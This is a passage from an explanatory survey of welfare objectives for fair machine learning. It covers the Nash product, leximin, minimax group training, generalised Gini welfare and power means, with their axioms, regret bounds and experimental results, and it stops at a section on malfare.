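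The two-party case shows why. The ratios of (8, 2) to (4, 4) are 2 and ½, and so are the ratios of (4, 4) to (2, 8), so if (8, 2) ranks above (4, 4), then (4, 4) ranks above (2, 8). That would put (8, 2) above (2, 8), which violates anonymity. Ranking (8, 2) below (4, 4) leads to the same contradiction, so the two vectors, which both have a product of 16, must tie. In the same way, every vector with positive entries ties with the vector of equal entries that has the same product, and by Pareto optimality, vectors of equal entries rank higher when their entries are larger.

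Mandal and Gan's proof for n parties represents each utility vector by a policy that always takes the same action. It needs four actions because one step compares two arbitrary vectors with two reference vectors that each give every party the same utility. The proof covers strictly positive utilities, for which the ratios exist.

In Mandal and Gan's comparison of objectives, the minimum fails independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality, although maximin satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in Nash's sense. These results are compatible because Nash's axiom concerns the removal of options, while Mandal and Gan's is a condition on ratios and therefore includes scale invariance, which the minimum violates. In their counterexample, one policy gives two parties (1/2, 1/2) per step and another gives them (3/4, 3/8), so the first policy has the higher minimum. Multiplying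 the second party's rewards by four changes these vectors to (1/2, 2) and (3/4, 3/2). The second policy now has the higher minimum, even though no option has been removed and the ratio of each party's rewards under the two policies is unchanged. Generalised Gini welfare fails for the same reason.

The uniqueness theorem counts against other welfare functions only if scale invariance is reasonable. It is reasonable when the parties' rewards come from separate sources and nobody knows how their units compare. But a designer who can measure everyone's utility on one scale has no reason to discard that information, and the theorem is then no argument against maximising the sum or the minimum of utilities.

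### What the product guarantees

The inequality in the second step of Nash's proof is also a guarantee. If u* maximises the product over a convex feasible set and every fallback is zero, then for every feasible u

u₁/u*₁ + … + uₙ/u*ₙ ≤ n.

In other words, no move away from u* increases utilities in percentage terms on average. Moving from B to A raises the first user's utility by 67% and lowers the second user's by 75%. Moving from B to C lowers the first user's by 25% and raises the second user's by 12.5%. The product balances proportional gains against proportional losses, as the sum does with absolute ones, and this is perhaps the most intuitive argument for it.

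No single ratio in the inequality can exceed n, so every party gets at least 1/n of the most it could get under any policy. Mandal and Gan state this result as a comparison with the maximin policy and show by example that the fraction cannot be improved. In their example, one action gives every party a small reward δ, and the other gives the first party almost nothing and everyone else 1. Maximin always takes the first action, but the product-maximising policy takes it only about 1/n of the time. With ten parties, the worst-off party therefore gets about a tenth of what maximin would give it. A defender of the product would point out that the other nine gain far more in proportion.

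A second guarantee comes from the theory of fair division, which studies how to divide goods among people who value them differently. One person envies another if they would rather have the other's bundle. Envy is sometimes unavoidable when goods are indivisible, as with one good and two people, so economists use a weaker standard called envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that any envy disappear once some single good is removed from the envied bundle. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) recounts a 2019 proof by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues that an allocation maximising the product of utilities is both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. The proof assumes additive values, meaning that a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its goods.

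Take two people and three goods.

| | Good a | Good b | Good c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's value | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second person's value | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Giving b and c to the first person and a to the second yields the highest product, 9 × 5 = 45. The second person would prefer b and c together, worth 6 to them, but not either good alone. Maximising the sum gives all three goods to the first person, and the second would still envy the first if any one good were removed.

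Maximin gives a to the first person and b and c to the second, which also meets the standard. But if the first person's values are recorded in units ten times larger, so they become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, maximin gives a and b to the first person and only c to the second. The second person now has a good worth 2 and envies a bundle worth 9, which would still be worth 4 without a. Envy does not depend on units, because each person compares bundles on their own scale, so a rule that does depend on units can fail the standard when only the units change.

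The proof shows where the product comes in. Suppose person i holds bundle I, person j holds bundle J, and i envies j whichever single good leaves J. Write vᵢ and vⱼ for their valuations. Among the goods in J that i values, let g be the one with the lowest ratio vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g). This ratio is at most vⱼ(J)/vᵢ(J), and i's remaining envy means that vᵢ(I) + vᵢ(g) < vᵢ(J). Multiplying the two inequalities gives

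vⱼ(g)(vᵢ(I) + vᵢ(g)) < vᵢ(g)vⱼ(J),

which rearranges to (vᵢ(I) + vᵢ(g))(vⱼ(J) − vⱼ(g)) > vᵢ(I)vⱼ(J). Handing g to i would therefore raise the product, so the allocation did not maximise it.

Finding the allocation that maximises the product is NP-hard even for simple valuations, so no known fast method solves every case. The guarantee about envy also applies only where a system hands out separate shares, such as deliveries or computing time. It doesn't apply when everyone uses the same language model, because there are no separate shares to compare.

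### Zeros, fallbacks and larger feasible sets

If some party gets exactly its fallback whatever the system does, every product is zero and the rule cannot rank the policies. Nash's assumptions exclude this case. When it arises, a designer can leave that party out, since no available policy helps or harms it, and maximise the product for the rest. In fair division, the usual solution is to first give as many people as possible a positive utility, then maximise the product among them.

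Utilities close to zero are a harder case for the product. Suppose a third user gets 0.001 under policy A and 0.0001 under B and C. The products are then 0.01, 0.0024 and about 0.002, so A wins because of a difference of 0.0009 in the third user's utility. A defender can reply that this difference can't be called small without common units, and that it is a tenfold gain for the third user. The reply is weaker when the figures are estimates, because an error of a thousandth could decide the outcome.

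The designer also has to choose the disagreement point. If the first user's fallback in the running example rises from 0 to 5, the best mixture of policies moves from (6, 4) to about (8.2, 2.4). This seems right in a negotiation, because someone with a good alternative can hold out for more. But in a learning system, the natural fallback is often the performance of the existing system, so whoever that system favours would keep an advantage. Setting every fallback to zero reward, as Mandal and Gan do, can also affect which policy is best. If the second user gets a bonus of 10 under every policy and the fallback stays at zero, A has the highest product, even though the bonus does not depend on what the system does.

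Finally, new options can make someone worse off. Suppose the developer finds a policy D that gives the two users (12, 3). Its product is 36, so the system switches from B to D, and the second user drops from 4 to 3 because the system has become more capable. Maximin would stay with C and harm nobody, but judging the users equally well off at C requires common units of utility. For a defender of the product, D is a good trade because it doubles the first user's utility and reduces the second user's by a quarter.

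### How hard the product is to learn

An agent that does not know its environment has to learn which policy is best. Mandal and Gan measure the welfare it loses while learning by its regret, which is the gap in welfare between the best policy and the policy in use, added up over T episodes. For an environment with S states and A actions, they prove upper bounds on regret for three objectives. The bound for the product grows exponentially with the number of parties n, while the bounds for the minimum and generalised Gini welfare do not depend on n. The table omits logarithmic factors, and its last column shows each bound divided by the largest value the objective can take.

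| Objective | Regret bound | Largest value | Bound relative to largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | Hⁿ | nHS√(AT) |
| Minimum | H²S√(AT) | H | HS√(AT) |
| Generalised Gini | H²S√(AT) | H | HS√(AT) |

Each reward is at most 1, so a party's utility is at most H and the product is at most Hⁿ. Relative to these maxima, the bound for the product is only n times as large as the other bounds.

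Mandal and Gan also prove a lower bound for the product, of order n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT), so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth on their measure. But all parties have the same rewards in the environment used to prove this bound. The best policy gives each party about (½ + Δ)H, for some small Δ, and a policy that misses the best action gives each about H/2. The products for these two policies differ by at least 2nΔ(H/2)ⁿ, whereas the geometric means differ by ΔH, however many parties there are. The exponential growth in this environment therefore comes entirely from using the product instead of the geometric mean.

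Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, call the raw product an unnatural objective because multiplying everyone's utility by c multiplies the geometric mean by c but the product of N utilities by c^N. They study a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state in which the learner repeatedly picks one of K actions, called arms, and sees the resulting utilities. Earlier researchers had achieved regret of order √T over T rounds for the raw product. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible order in T for the geometric mean is T^((N−1)/N). Average regret per round therefore falls as T^(−1/N), and halving it takes about 4 times as many rounds with two parties and 1,024 times as many with ten.

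The geometric mean therefore has its own exponential penalty, caused by utilities near zero. If nine of ten parties have utility 1, raising the tenth from 0 to one millionth adds one millionth to the product but about 0.25 to the geometric mean. In the hardest cases that Zhang and colleagues construct, one arm gives one party a tiny utility, every other arm gives that party nothing, and the learner cannot find the right arm in time. If every arm gives every party at least some fixed positive amount, the geometric mean changes less steeply and regret of order √T is possible again.

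The achievable regret also depends on what the learner observes. When an adversary sets the utilities in each round and the learner sees only the utilities of the arm it picked, Zhang and colleagues show that no algorithm can make average regret vanish, for either the product or the geometric mean. If the learner instead sees the utilities of all arms after each round, they show that an algorithm can achieve regret of order √T over T rounds for the geometric mean, with a bound that does not depend on the number of parties.

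Another line of research treats each round as a different person. In a clinical trial, for example, the arms are k drugs and round t is the tth patient. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define Nash regret as

μ* − (E[μ₁] × … × E[μ_T])^(1/T),

where μ* is the mean reward of the best drug and E[μₜ] is the expected mean reward of the drug that patient t receives. Their algorithm achieves Nash regret of order √(k log T / T). Ordinary average regret cannot fall faster than √(k/T), and Nash regret is never smaller than average regret, so the fairer objective costs almost nothing extra.

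There are now T parties, yet the exponential penalty has disappeared because any patient can receive the best drug. If the algorithm picks early drugs uniformly at random, each early patient expects at least μ*/k, and no factor in the product is close to zero unless μ* is. The randomness is essential, and Barman and colleagues show that the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which picks whichever drug has the highest plausible mean, fails. In their example, one drug has mean 1 and the other has mean (2e)^(−T). If the first patient is certain to receive the worse drug, that one factor reduces the geometric mean to at most 1/(2e), or about 0.18, however well the algorithm treats everyone else.

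Later papers simplify and extend the method. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) shows that UCB is nearly optimal when it is run after a period of random exploration that ends once a sufficiently good arm is evident from the data. The method also allows individual rewards to be negative, as when a drug that helps on average harms some patients. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026), by the same researchers, covers arms described by d features and cuts the growth of Nash regret with d from d^(5/4) to d, the best possible order. Its exploration phase includes random draws that give each patient at least 1/(d + 1) of the best expected reward, which keeps the geometric mean from falling close to zero.

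These guarantees concern each patient's expected reward before the random draw. Ghosh instead takes the geometric mean over the drugs actually given in one run of the trial, which makes zeros a problem again. If one drug has a mean of zero, giving it to a single patient makes the product zero, so no algorithm that might try every drug can succeed. Ghosh therefore assumes that every drug has a positive mean, and obtains nearly the same rate as Barman and colleagues.

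### A language model trained on the geometric mean

In *GTAlign*, the language model first writes out a payoff matrix for itself and the user, covering actions such as answering directly or asking a clarifying question. It then selects the combination of actions with the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs. Reinforcement learning rewards the final response by √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. The paper justifies this formula on the grounds that the reward is zero if either welfare is zero, so training cannot ignore one side, and that improvements count for more on the side that is worse off.

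Both welfare scores, U and L, are weighted averages, with weights that the researchers fixed in advance. U gives half its weight to answer quality and half to short responses and short reasoning. L gives 40% to answer quality, 20% to response length, and 40% to whether the model follows the required reasoning format and builds a good payoff matrix.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety prompts. On these kinds of task, social welfare rose by 7.2% and answer quality by 4.9% compared with the baselines. On three datasets from outside the training set, the gains were 10.5% and 7.4%. In a user study, satisfaction rose by 11.3%. The welfare figures are the least informative of these results because the training rewarded welfare.

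The axioms do little to justify this use of the product. Scale invariance protects against arbitrary units, but here the researchers built both scales, and changing the weights inside U or L can change which response is best. The two parties' interests also overlap, since answer quality and brevity count towards both scores. In the paper's main example, a vague question and a direct answer give payoffs of (1, 1), while a detailed question and a fuller answer give (3, 3). The sum and the minimum are also higher at (3, 3), so the example supports cooperation but gives no reason to choose the product over other welfare functions.

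## The case for putting the worst-off first

Maximising the product of gains can take from the party that already has less, as in the switch from (6, 4) to (12, 3). Egalitarians reject such trades and favour rules that give priority to whoever has least, such as maximin and leximin.

### Rawls's difference principle

The best-known defence of this priority is Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, whose difference principle allows inequalities in income, wealth and positions of authority only if they most benefit the least advantaged. Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose this principle. He also argued that nobody deserves their talents or the family they grow up in, so the fortunate have no claim to benefit from these advantages unless the less fortunate benefit too.

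Economists obtained maximin by replacing Rawls's goods with utilities. In the running example, where policies A, B and C give two users (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5), maximin selects C. A defender of this choice can tell either user that both other policies would have left someone with less than 4.5.

Prioritarians reach a similar rule without objecting to inequality as such. Leximin is the limiting case of their view, in which the worse-off party's claim always takes priority. Neither maximin nor leximin lowers everybody's utility to make it more equal, but a rule based only on equality can.

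Requiring equal error rates across groups can make predictions worse for every group. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) compared this constraint with minimax training, which minimises the highest group error. They used COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending within two years. On the training data, minimax training gave group errors from 0.295 to about 0.325. Equalising the errors raised them to between 0.38 and 0.39 for every group, including the worst-off.

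### Ties among maximin policies

Suppose three policies give three users utilities of (4.5, 4.5, 4.5), (4.5, 5, 20) and (4.5, 7, 8). All three have a minimum of 4.5, so maximin ranks them equally. A system trained to maximize the minimum could settle on the first policy, although both of the others are better for two users and worse for nobody. Strong Pareto efficiency rules out the first policy, but weak Pareto efficiency allows it. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utilities, which are 4.5, 5 and 7, and so ranks the third policy first.

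Diana and colleagues (2020) break ties differently, choosing the model with the lowest overall error among those with the lowest worst-group error. The equivalent for utilities is to choose the highest total, which selects the second policy. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) ask why a designer who puts the worst-off group first should drop that concern once a single group's error is settled.

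### Hammond's equity axiom

The economist Peter Hammond found an axiom that separates leximin from its rivals. Suppose utility vectors u and v differ only for parties i and j, and

vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ.

Hammond equity applies when two outcomes differ only in the welfare of two people, and the same person is worse off in both. It requires the outcome that is better for that person to be at least as good as the other, even if the better-off person has less in it. The transfer principle requires the same when the better-off person loses exactly what the worse-off person gains, but Hammond equity sets no limit on the loss. It therefore ranks (6, 4) at least as high as (10, 1), and also (3, 2) at least as high as (1000, 1).

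Leximin is the only ranking of utility vectors that satisfies symmetry, strong Pareto efficiency and Hammond equity. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) proves a version of this theorem, and Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* gives a closely related derivation. The proof is short for two parties. Symmetry lets us write each of the vectors u and v with its lower entry first, so u₁ ≤ u₂ and v₁ ≤ v₂.

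1. If u₁ = v₁, strong Pareto efficiency favours the vector with the higher second entry. If the second entries are also equal, the vectors tie.
2. If u₁ > v₁ and u₂ ≥ v₂, strong Pareto efficiency ranks u above v.
3. If u₁ > v₁ and u₂ < v₂, pick a vector w with v₁ < w₁ < u₁ and w₁ < w₂ < u₂. By Hammond equity, w is at least as good as v. Strong Pareto efficiency ranks u above w, so u ranks above v.

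In each case the higher minimum wins, and the second entry breaks ties, which is leximin.

With more parties, repeated two-party comparisons have the same effect. Under Hammond equity, (1.2, 5, 100) is better than (1, 100, 100), and (1.4, 5, 5) is better than (1.2, 5, 100). By strong Pareto efficiency, (2, 6, 6) is better still, so it must rank above (1, 100, 100), although two parties lose 94 each and one gains 1. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a principle of equity for conflicts between two people extends to all social choices.

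D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They suppose that a planner can compare people's levels of utility but not the sizes of their gains, so the ranking must stay the same when the same increasing function transforms everybody's utilities. Together with symmetry, strong Pareto efficiency, separability and Arrow's independence condition, this requirement implies that either the worse-off party wins every two-party conflict or the better-off party does. Those who reject the second possibility are left with leximin.

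### Training against an adversary

A learner can minimise the highest group error by playing a game. Let ε_k(h) be the error of model h on group k. The highest error equals the largest weighted average of the errors, because the largest average puts all the weight on the worst group. The problem is therefore

minimise over h the maximum over λ of λ₁ε₁(h) + … + λ_Kε_K(h),

where the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner chooses h, and an adversary chooses λ. In the algorithm of Diana and colleagues, each weight starts at the group's share of the data. Each round then has two steps:

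1. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted error.
2. The adversary multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηε_k(h)), where η is a step size, so groups with high errors count for more in the next round.

The final system picks one of the models from the T rounds at random. For K groups, its highest group error is within ε of the best possible after ln K/(2ε²) rounds, which is about 11,500 rounds for ten groups and ε = 0.01. This guarantee assumes that the learner solves each weighted problem exactly. That is feasible for linear regression, but for classification the method is only a heuristic. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) uses a similar game for settings where people change their features to get a better result from the classifier.

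Because retraining a large neural network thousands of times would be impractical, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) updates the model and the group weights together. Its method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), draws an example at each step, raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

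Group DRO was tested on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label. In Waterbirds, waterbirds mostly appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one against land. In CelebA, the task is to predict the hair colour of celebrities, and few of the blond ones are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. "Fixed weights" in the table means sampling every group equally often.

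| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, fixed weights | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

These gains depended on regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Without it, a large network can bring every group's training loss close to zero, leaving no high-loss group for group DRO to give more weight. With standard settings on CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

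The adversary also matters in theory. If the losses are convex, some fixed weights would produce the same model, but nobody knows those weights in advance. When the losses are not convex, Sagawa and colleagues give an example in which the minimax model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting produces a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

### Leximin in stages

Leximin requires solving a sequence of such problems. The first stage finds γ₁, the lowest achievable value of the highest group error. The second minimises the second-highest error among models that achieve γ₁, which gives γ₂. The third minimises the third-highest error among models that achieve both, and so on.

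The second-highest error is awkward to optimise because it is not convex. If one model has errors of (0.5, 0) on two groups and another has (0, 0.5), each has a second-highest error of 0, but an even mixture of the two has 0.25. Diana and colleagues instead limit the sum of the errors for every set of j groups at stage j. Once the earlier stages have fixed the higher errors, this is equivalent to limiting the jth-highest error, and every constraint is convex. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of groups, but the adversary can find the most violated one by sorting the groups by error.

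Estimation error causes a deeper problem. Take two models and three groups, with a tiny positive number α:

- h₁ has errors of (0.5, 0.5, 0).
- h₂ has errors of (0.5 + 2α, 0, 0.5).

The lowest possible maximum is 0.5, and only h₁ achieves it, so exact leximin selects h₁. If the learner slightly overestimates γ₁ as 0.5 + α, an even mixture of the models becomes admissible, with errors of (0.5 + α, 0.25, 0.25). The second stage selects this mixture because it halves the second-highest error, and the third group's error rises from 0 to 0.25. An arbitrarily small mistake at the first stage can have this effect.

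Diana and colleagues respond by redefining approximate fairness. They accept a model if some set of errors at the successive stages, each no larger than α, would make it the leximin choice. Both h₁ and the even mixture then qualify. With enough data from each group, a model that meets this standard on the training sample also approximately meets it on the population. The guarantee is stable because it does not determine which of the two models is right, even though they treat the third group very differently.

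*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) gives another method for systems that can randomise. It uses an algorithm that maximises sums of utilities to find a leximin-best lottery over outcomes. A lottery is an α-approximation if leximin ranks its expected utilities at least as high as α times those of any other lottery.

### Generalised Gini welfare as a middle position

Generalised Gini welfare, which gives the largest weight to the lowest utility, lies between the sum and leximin. In the running example, A scores highest with equal weights, as it does under the sum. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A, B and C score 3.7, 4.6 and 4.5, so B ranks first. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, C ranks first, as it does under leximin.

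The rule also has an adversary, which assigns a fixed list of weights to the parties, and the score is the lowest weighted sum it can produce. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) uses this property. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two possible assignments give A scores of 7.3 and 3.7, so the rule takes 3.7. The adversary in minimax training is less restricted, because it can put all the weight on one group.

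Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms to this objective, with each weight half the one before. They tested the algorithms on conserving sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights serving four roads, and sharing a data centre's bandwidth among 16 hosts. In all three tests, the adapted versions had higher Gini welfare and less inequality than the originals. Their average outcome was somewhat worse in the conservation and traffic tests.

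These algorithms learn one policy for one set of weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trains a single network that takes the weights as an input, so users can choose them later. One version also records the rewards each party has already received. Suppose two parties have received (10, 0), and the agent must choose between adding (0, 10) and adding (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off party and 0.2 on the other, the future rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favours adding (5, 5). Including past rewards gives totals of (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so adding (0, 10) is better.

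The paper tests its methods on the two species, on a grid world with three resources and on web advertising for seven products, with five runs each. Its methods had the highest welfare scores on all three tasks, but the baselines did not train on welfare. Hypervolume is more neutral because it measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies covers. On this measure, the version that combined memory with randomised actions scored 2.91 against 2.82 for the best baseline on the species task, 24.4 against 17.5 on the grid and 10.62 against 10.55 on advertising, in units that differ by task. Only the difference on the grid is large compared with the variation between runs.

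The paper also states that the best policy under generalised Gini welfare always maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. This holds only if the system can mix policies. Suppose it must instead choose one of three policies, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to two parties. With a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off party and 0.3 on the better-off one, generalised Gini welfare favours (4, 4), which scores 4 while the others score 3. But if each party's weight is fixed in advance, one of the other two policies always has a weighted average of at least 5, so a search confined to weighted sums would miss (4, 4), the fairest policy.

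### Unlimited sacrifice

Under leximin, a tiny gain for the worst-off party justifies any loss to any number of better-off parties, provided nobody ends up below the worst-off party's new level. D'Aspremont and Gevers call the equity axiom "extremist" and describe leximin as a dictatorship of the lowest rank that is not indifferent. The axiom can also conflict with other egalitarian measures. It favours (11, 11, 1000, 1000) over (10, 100, 1000, 1000), although the first is more unequal by the Gini coefficient.

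One reply is that "tiny gain" and "huge loss" have no meaning if only levels of utility are comparable. This reply helps little in machine learning, where designers can usually compare changes in error rates or deliveries. Rawls answered that the difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions, not to such abstract possibilities. He thought that in real economies, large gains for one class rarely come with tiny losses for another. But an optimiser may find exactly these extreme trades when it maximises a training objective.

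The measured losses have nevertheless been small. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 41 points.

A designer can also limit the sacrifice directly. Diana and colleagues let the designer set a ceiling on every group's error, then minimise overall error while keeping each group within that ceiling. The same method works for false positives, which on COMPAS are people wrongly predicted to reoffend. Eliminating false positives in every group raised overall error to 0.44, but allowing each group a false positive rate of up to 0.05 brought it down to 0.39.

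Generalised Gini welfare can give strong priority to the worst-off party while limiting the losses to others that its gain can justify. Suppose each weight is half the one before, starting from the worst-off party, and nobody changes rank. A gain of 1 for the worst-off party then outweighs a loss of 1 for every other party, however many there are. With three or more parties, it does not outweigh a loss of 2 for each of the others.

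### Noisy and hard-to-serve groups

If one group's labels are coin tosses, no model can bring its error below 0.5. Minimax training then puts all the weight on that group and no longer distinguishes between models that keep the other groups' errors below 0.5. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing errors on the next-worst group. However, if a model could lower the noisy group's error to 0.499 by raising every other group's from 0.1 to 0.2, leximin would choose it. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable error would remove the problem, but requires estimating that error.

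Even with clean labels, the highest group error is hard to estimate when some groups are small. The gap between a group's training error and its true error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the group's number of examples, so the smallest group contributes most of the uncertainty. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where C is a constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they made C too large, the model did better on small groups at the expense of larger ones.

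### Discontinuity

Anyone who accepts symmetry, strong Pareto efficiency and Hammond equity must also accept leximin's sudden reversals, because no other ranking satisfies all three. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (2026) describes a similar conflict for infinitely many generations. The paper constructs a ranking that satisfies Hammond equity but is lexicographic. Earlier results show that in many such settings no numerical welfare function can satisfy both equity and Pareto requirements.

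A designer who insists on continuity can weaken strong Pareto efficiency or give up Hammond equity. If the designer keeps Hammond equity and symmetry but requires only weak Pareto efficiency, maximin is the only continuous rule, and it ties outcomes whose worst-off members are equally well off. Generalised Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights keeps strong Pareto efficiency but violates Hammond equity. Leximin ranks (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 5) for every positive ε, whereas Gini weights of 0.9 and 0.1 do so only if ε is greater than 1/3. With these weights, an estimation error of 0.001 in one person's welfare changes the score by less than 0.001, so it can reverse only choices that were already close.

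## The case for a family of objectives with an adjustable parameter

Generalised Gini welfare avoids leximin's sudden reversals but violates separability, so a party that no policy affects can change which policy wins. A designer who insists on both continuity and separability can instead use the power means, another compromise between the sum and the minimum. Defenders of this family argue that widely accepted axioms rule out every other objective and leave only the number p open. They regard the choice of p, which sets how much priority the worse-off get, as a value judgement that cannot be settled by mathematics.

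### The power-mean theorem

Cousins derived the family for machine learning in 2021. Let W(u; w) be the welfare of groups with utilities u₁, …, uₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, which add up to 1 and usually reflect the groups' sizes. Besides continuity, symmetry and separability, Cousins assumes three axioms:

- Strict monotonicity: if every utility is positive, raising any of them raises W.
- Multiplicative linearity: multiplying every utility by the same factor multiplies W by that factor.
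- Unit scale: if every group has utility 1, W is 1.

Only the weighted power means satisfy all six axioms:

W(u; w) = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p),

or, at p = 0, the weighted geometric mean u₁^w₁ × … × uₙ^wₙ. The proof has three steps.

1. As in Fleming's argument, with at least three parties the ranking must follow a weighted sum of f(uᵢ), for some increasing function f. Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman proved results of this kind in 1959 and 1968.
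2. Multiplying everyone's utility by c must not change the ranking, so f(cx) must equal f(x) multiplied by one constant plus another, where both constants depend only on c. The only continuous increasing functions with this property are, up to a choice of zero and unit, xᵖ for positive p, −xᵖ for negative p, and the logarithm.
3. By multiplicative linearity and unit scale, W is x when everyone has utility x. Every vector ties with some vector of equal entries, so its welfare is that common entry, which the formula above computes.

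So far p can be any real number, but the transfer principle limits it to 1 or less. At p = 2, for example, evening out utilities of (6, 4) to (5, 5) lowers W from about 5.10 to 5. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. Its transfer principle requires only that some small transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off does not lower welfare. Another axiom, about weights, requires that splitting a group into two parts with the same utility leaves welfare unchanged.

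The table shows the scores of policies A, B and C at several values of p, with equal weights for the two users. Bold marks the highest score in each row.

| p | A: (10, 1) | B: (6, 4) | C: (4.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | **5.50** | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| ½ | 4.33 | **4.95** | 4.50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 3.16 | **4.90** | 4.50 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1.82 | **4.80** | 4.50 |
| −10 | 1.07 | 4.28 | **4.50** |
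| limit at minus infinity (minimum) | 1.00 | 4.00 | **4.50** |

If the system must pick one of the three, it picks A when p is above about 0.77, C when p is below about −4.7, and B in between. The minimum fails strict monotonicity, so it belongs to the family only as a limit.

Each score is the utility that, if every user had it, would be as good as the actual outcome. At p = 0, policy A is as good as giving each user a utility of 3.16, which is 42.5% below its mean of 5.5. Economists call this percentage the Atkinson index of inequality. A designer can therefore choose p by asking how much of the average they would give up for equality. The parameter also determines how much small gains to different users count relative to each other. At policy A, a small gain for the second user counts 10^(1−p) times as much as an equal gain for the first, which is about 3 times at p = ½ and 100 times at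 p = −1.

### Further axioms that conflict

Strict monotonicity covers only positive utilities. Cousins considers a stronger version, under which any group's gain raises welfare even if some group has zero utility. This is appealing because one group stuck at zero should not make everyone else's gains worthless. At p = ½, moving two groups' utilities from (0, 5) to (0, 50) raises welfare from 1.25 to 12.5. When p is 0 or below, welfare is zero before and after, so the stronger axiom requires p to be above 0.

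Another axiom requires welfare to fall to zero whenever any group's utility falls to zero, which restricts p to 0 or below. Cousins motivates it with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that benefits so much from resources that a utilitarian would give it everything. At p = ½, utilities of (0, 100) give a welfare of 25 and utilities of (20, 20) give 20, so a large enough benefit to one party can still justify leaving the other with nothing.

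No function can satisfy both axioms, because welfare that is always zero when one party has zero cannot also rise when another party gains. *GTAlign* lists both as requirements, but its formula, the geometric mean, does not rise when one side gains while the other has zero. Every power mean with p of 0 or below is zero when either side's utility is zero, so the zero-welfare requirement gives no reason to prefer the geometric mean to, say, the harmonic mean.

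A designer can come close to satisfying both axioms by setting p slightly above zero. At p = 0.1, (0, 10) scores about 0.01, so leaving someone with nothing is almost as bad as the second axiom requires, yet gains to the other party still count a little. When neither party's outcome is near zero, small changes in p matter much less. Policy A, for example, scores 3.38 at p = 0.1 and 2.96 at p = −0.1.

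A further axiom requires welfare to stay bounded when one group's utility grows without limit and the others' stay fixed. This holds only for p below 0. At p = −1, if the second of two users has utility 1, welfare stays below 2 however much the first gets. The geometric mean (p = 0) is unbounded in this case, but it falls to zero when any utility does. Cousins notes that only p = 0 has both properties, and the uniqueness theorem for the product also singles out p = 0.

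Heidari and colleagues, who had brought the same family into machine learning in 2018, used powers between 0 and 1. With these powers, any person's gain raises welfare, and so does evening out utilities. On COMPAS and on a dataset about crime in different communities, raising the minimum welfare they required reduced both inequality and accuracy, and inequality fell faster with smaller powers. On the crime data, however, the models met high minimums mainly by adding a constant to every prediction. The gap between groups' average predictions first narrowed and then widened again, because adding the same constant to everyone's prediction cannot close it.

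### Malfare

For malfare, the aggregate of group losses that Cousins minimises, the transfer principle works in reverse, so the same theorem gives power means with p of 1 or more:

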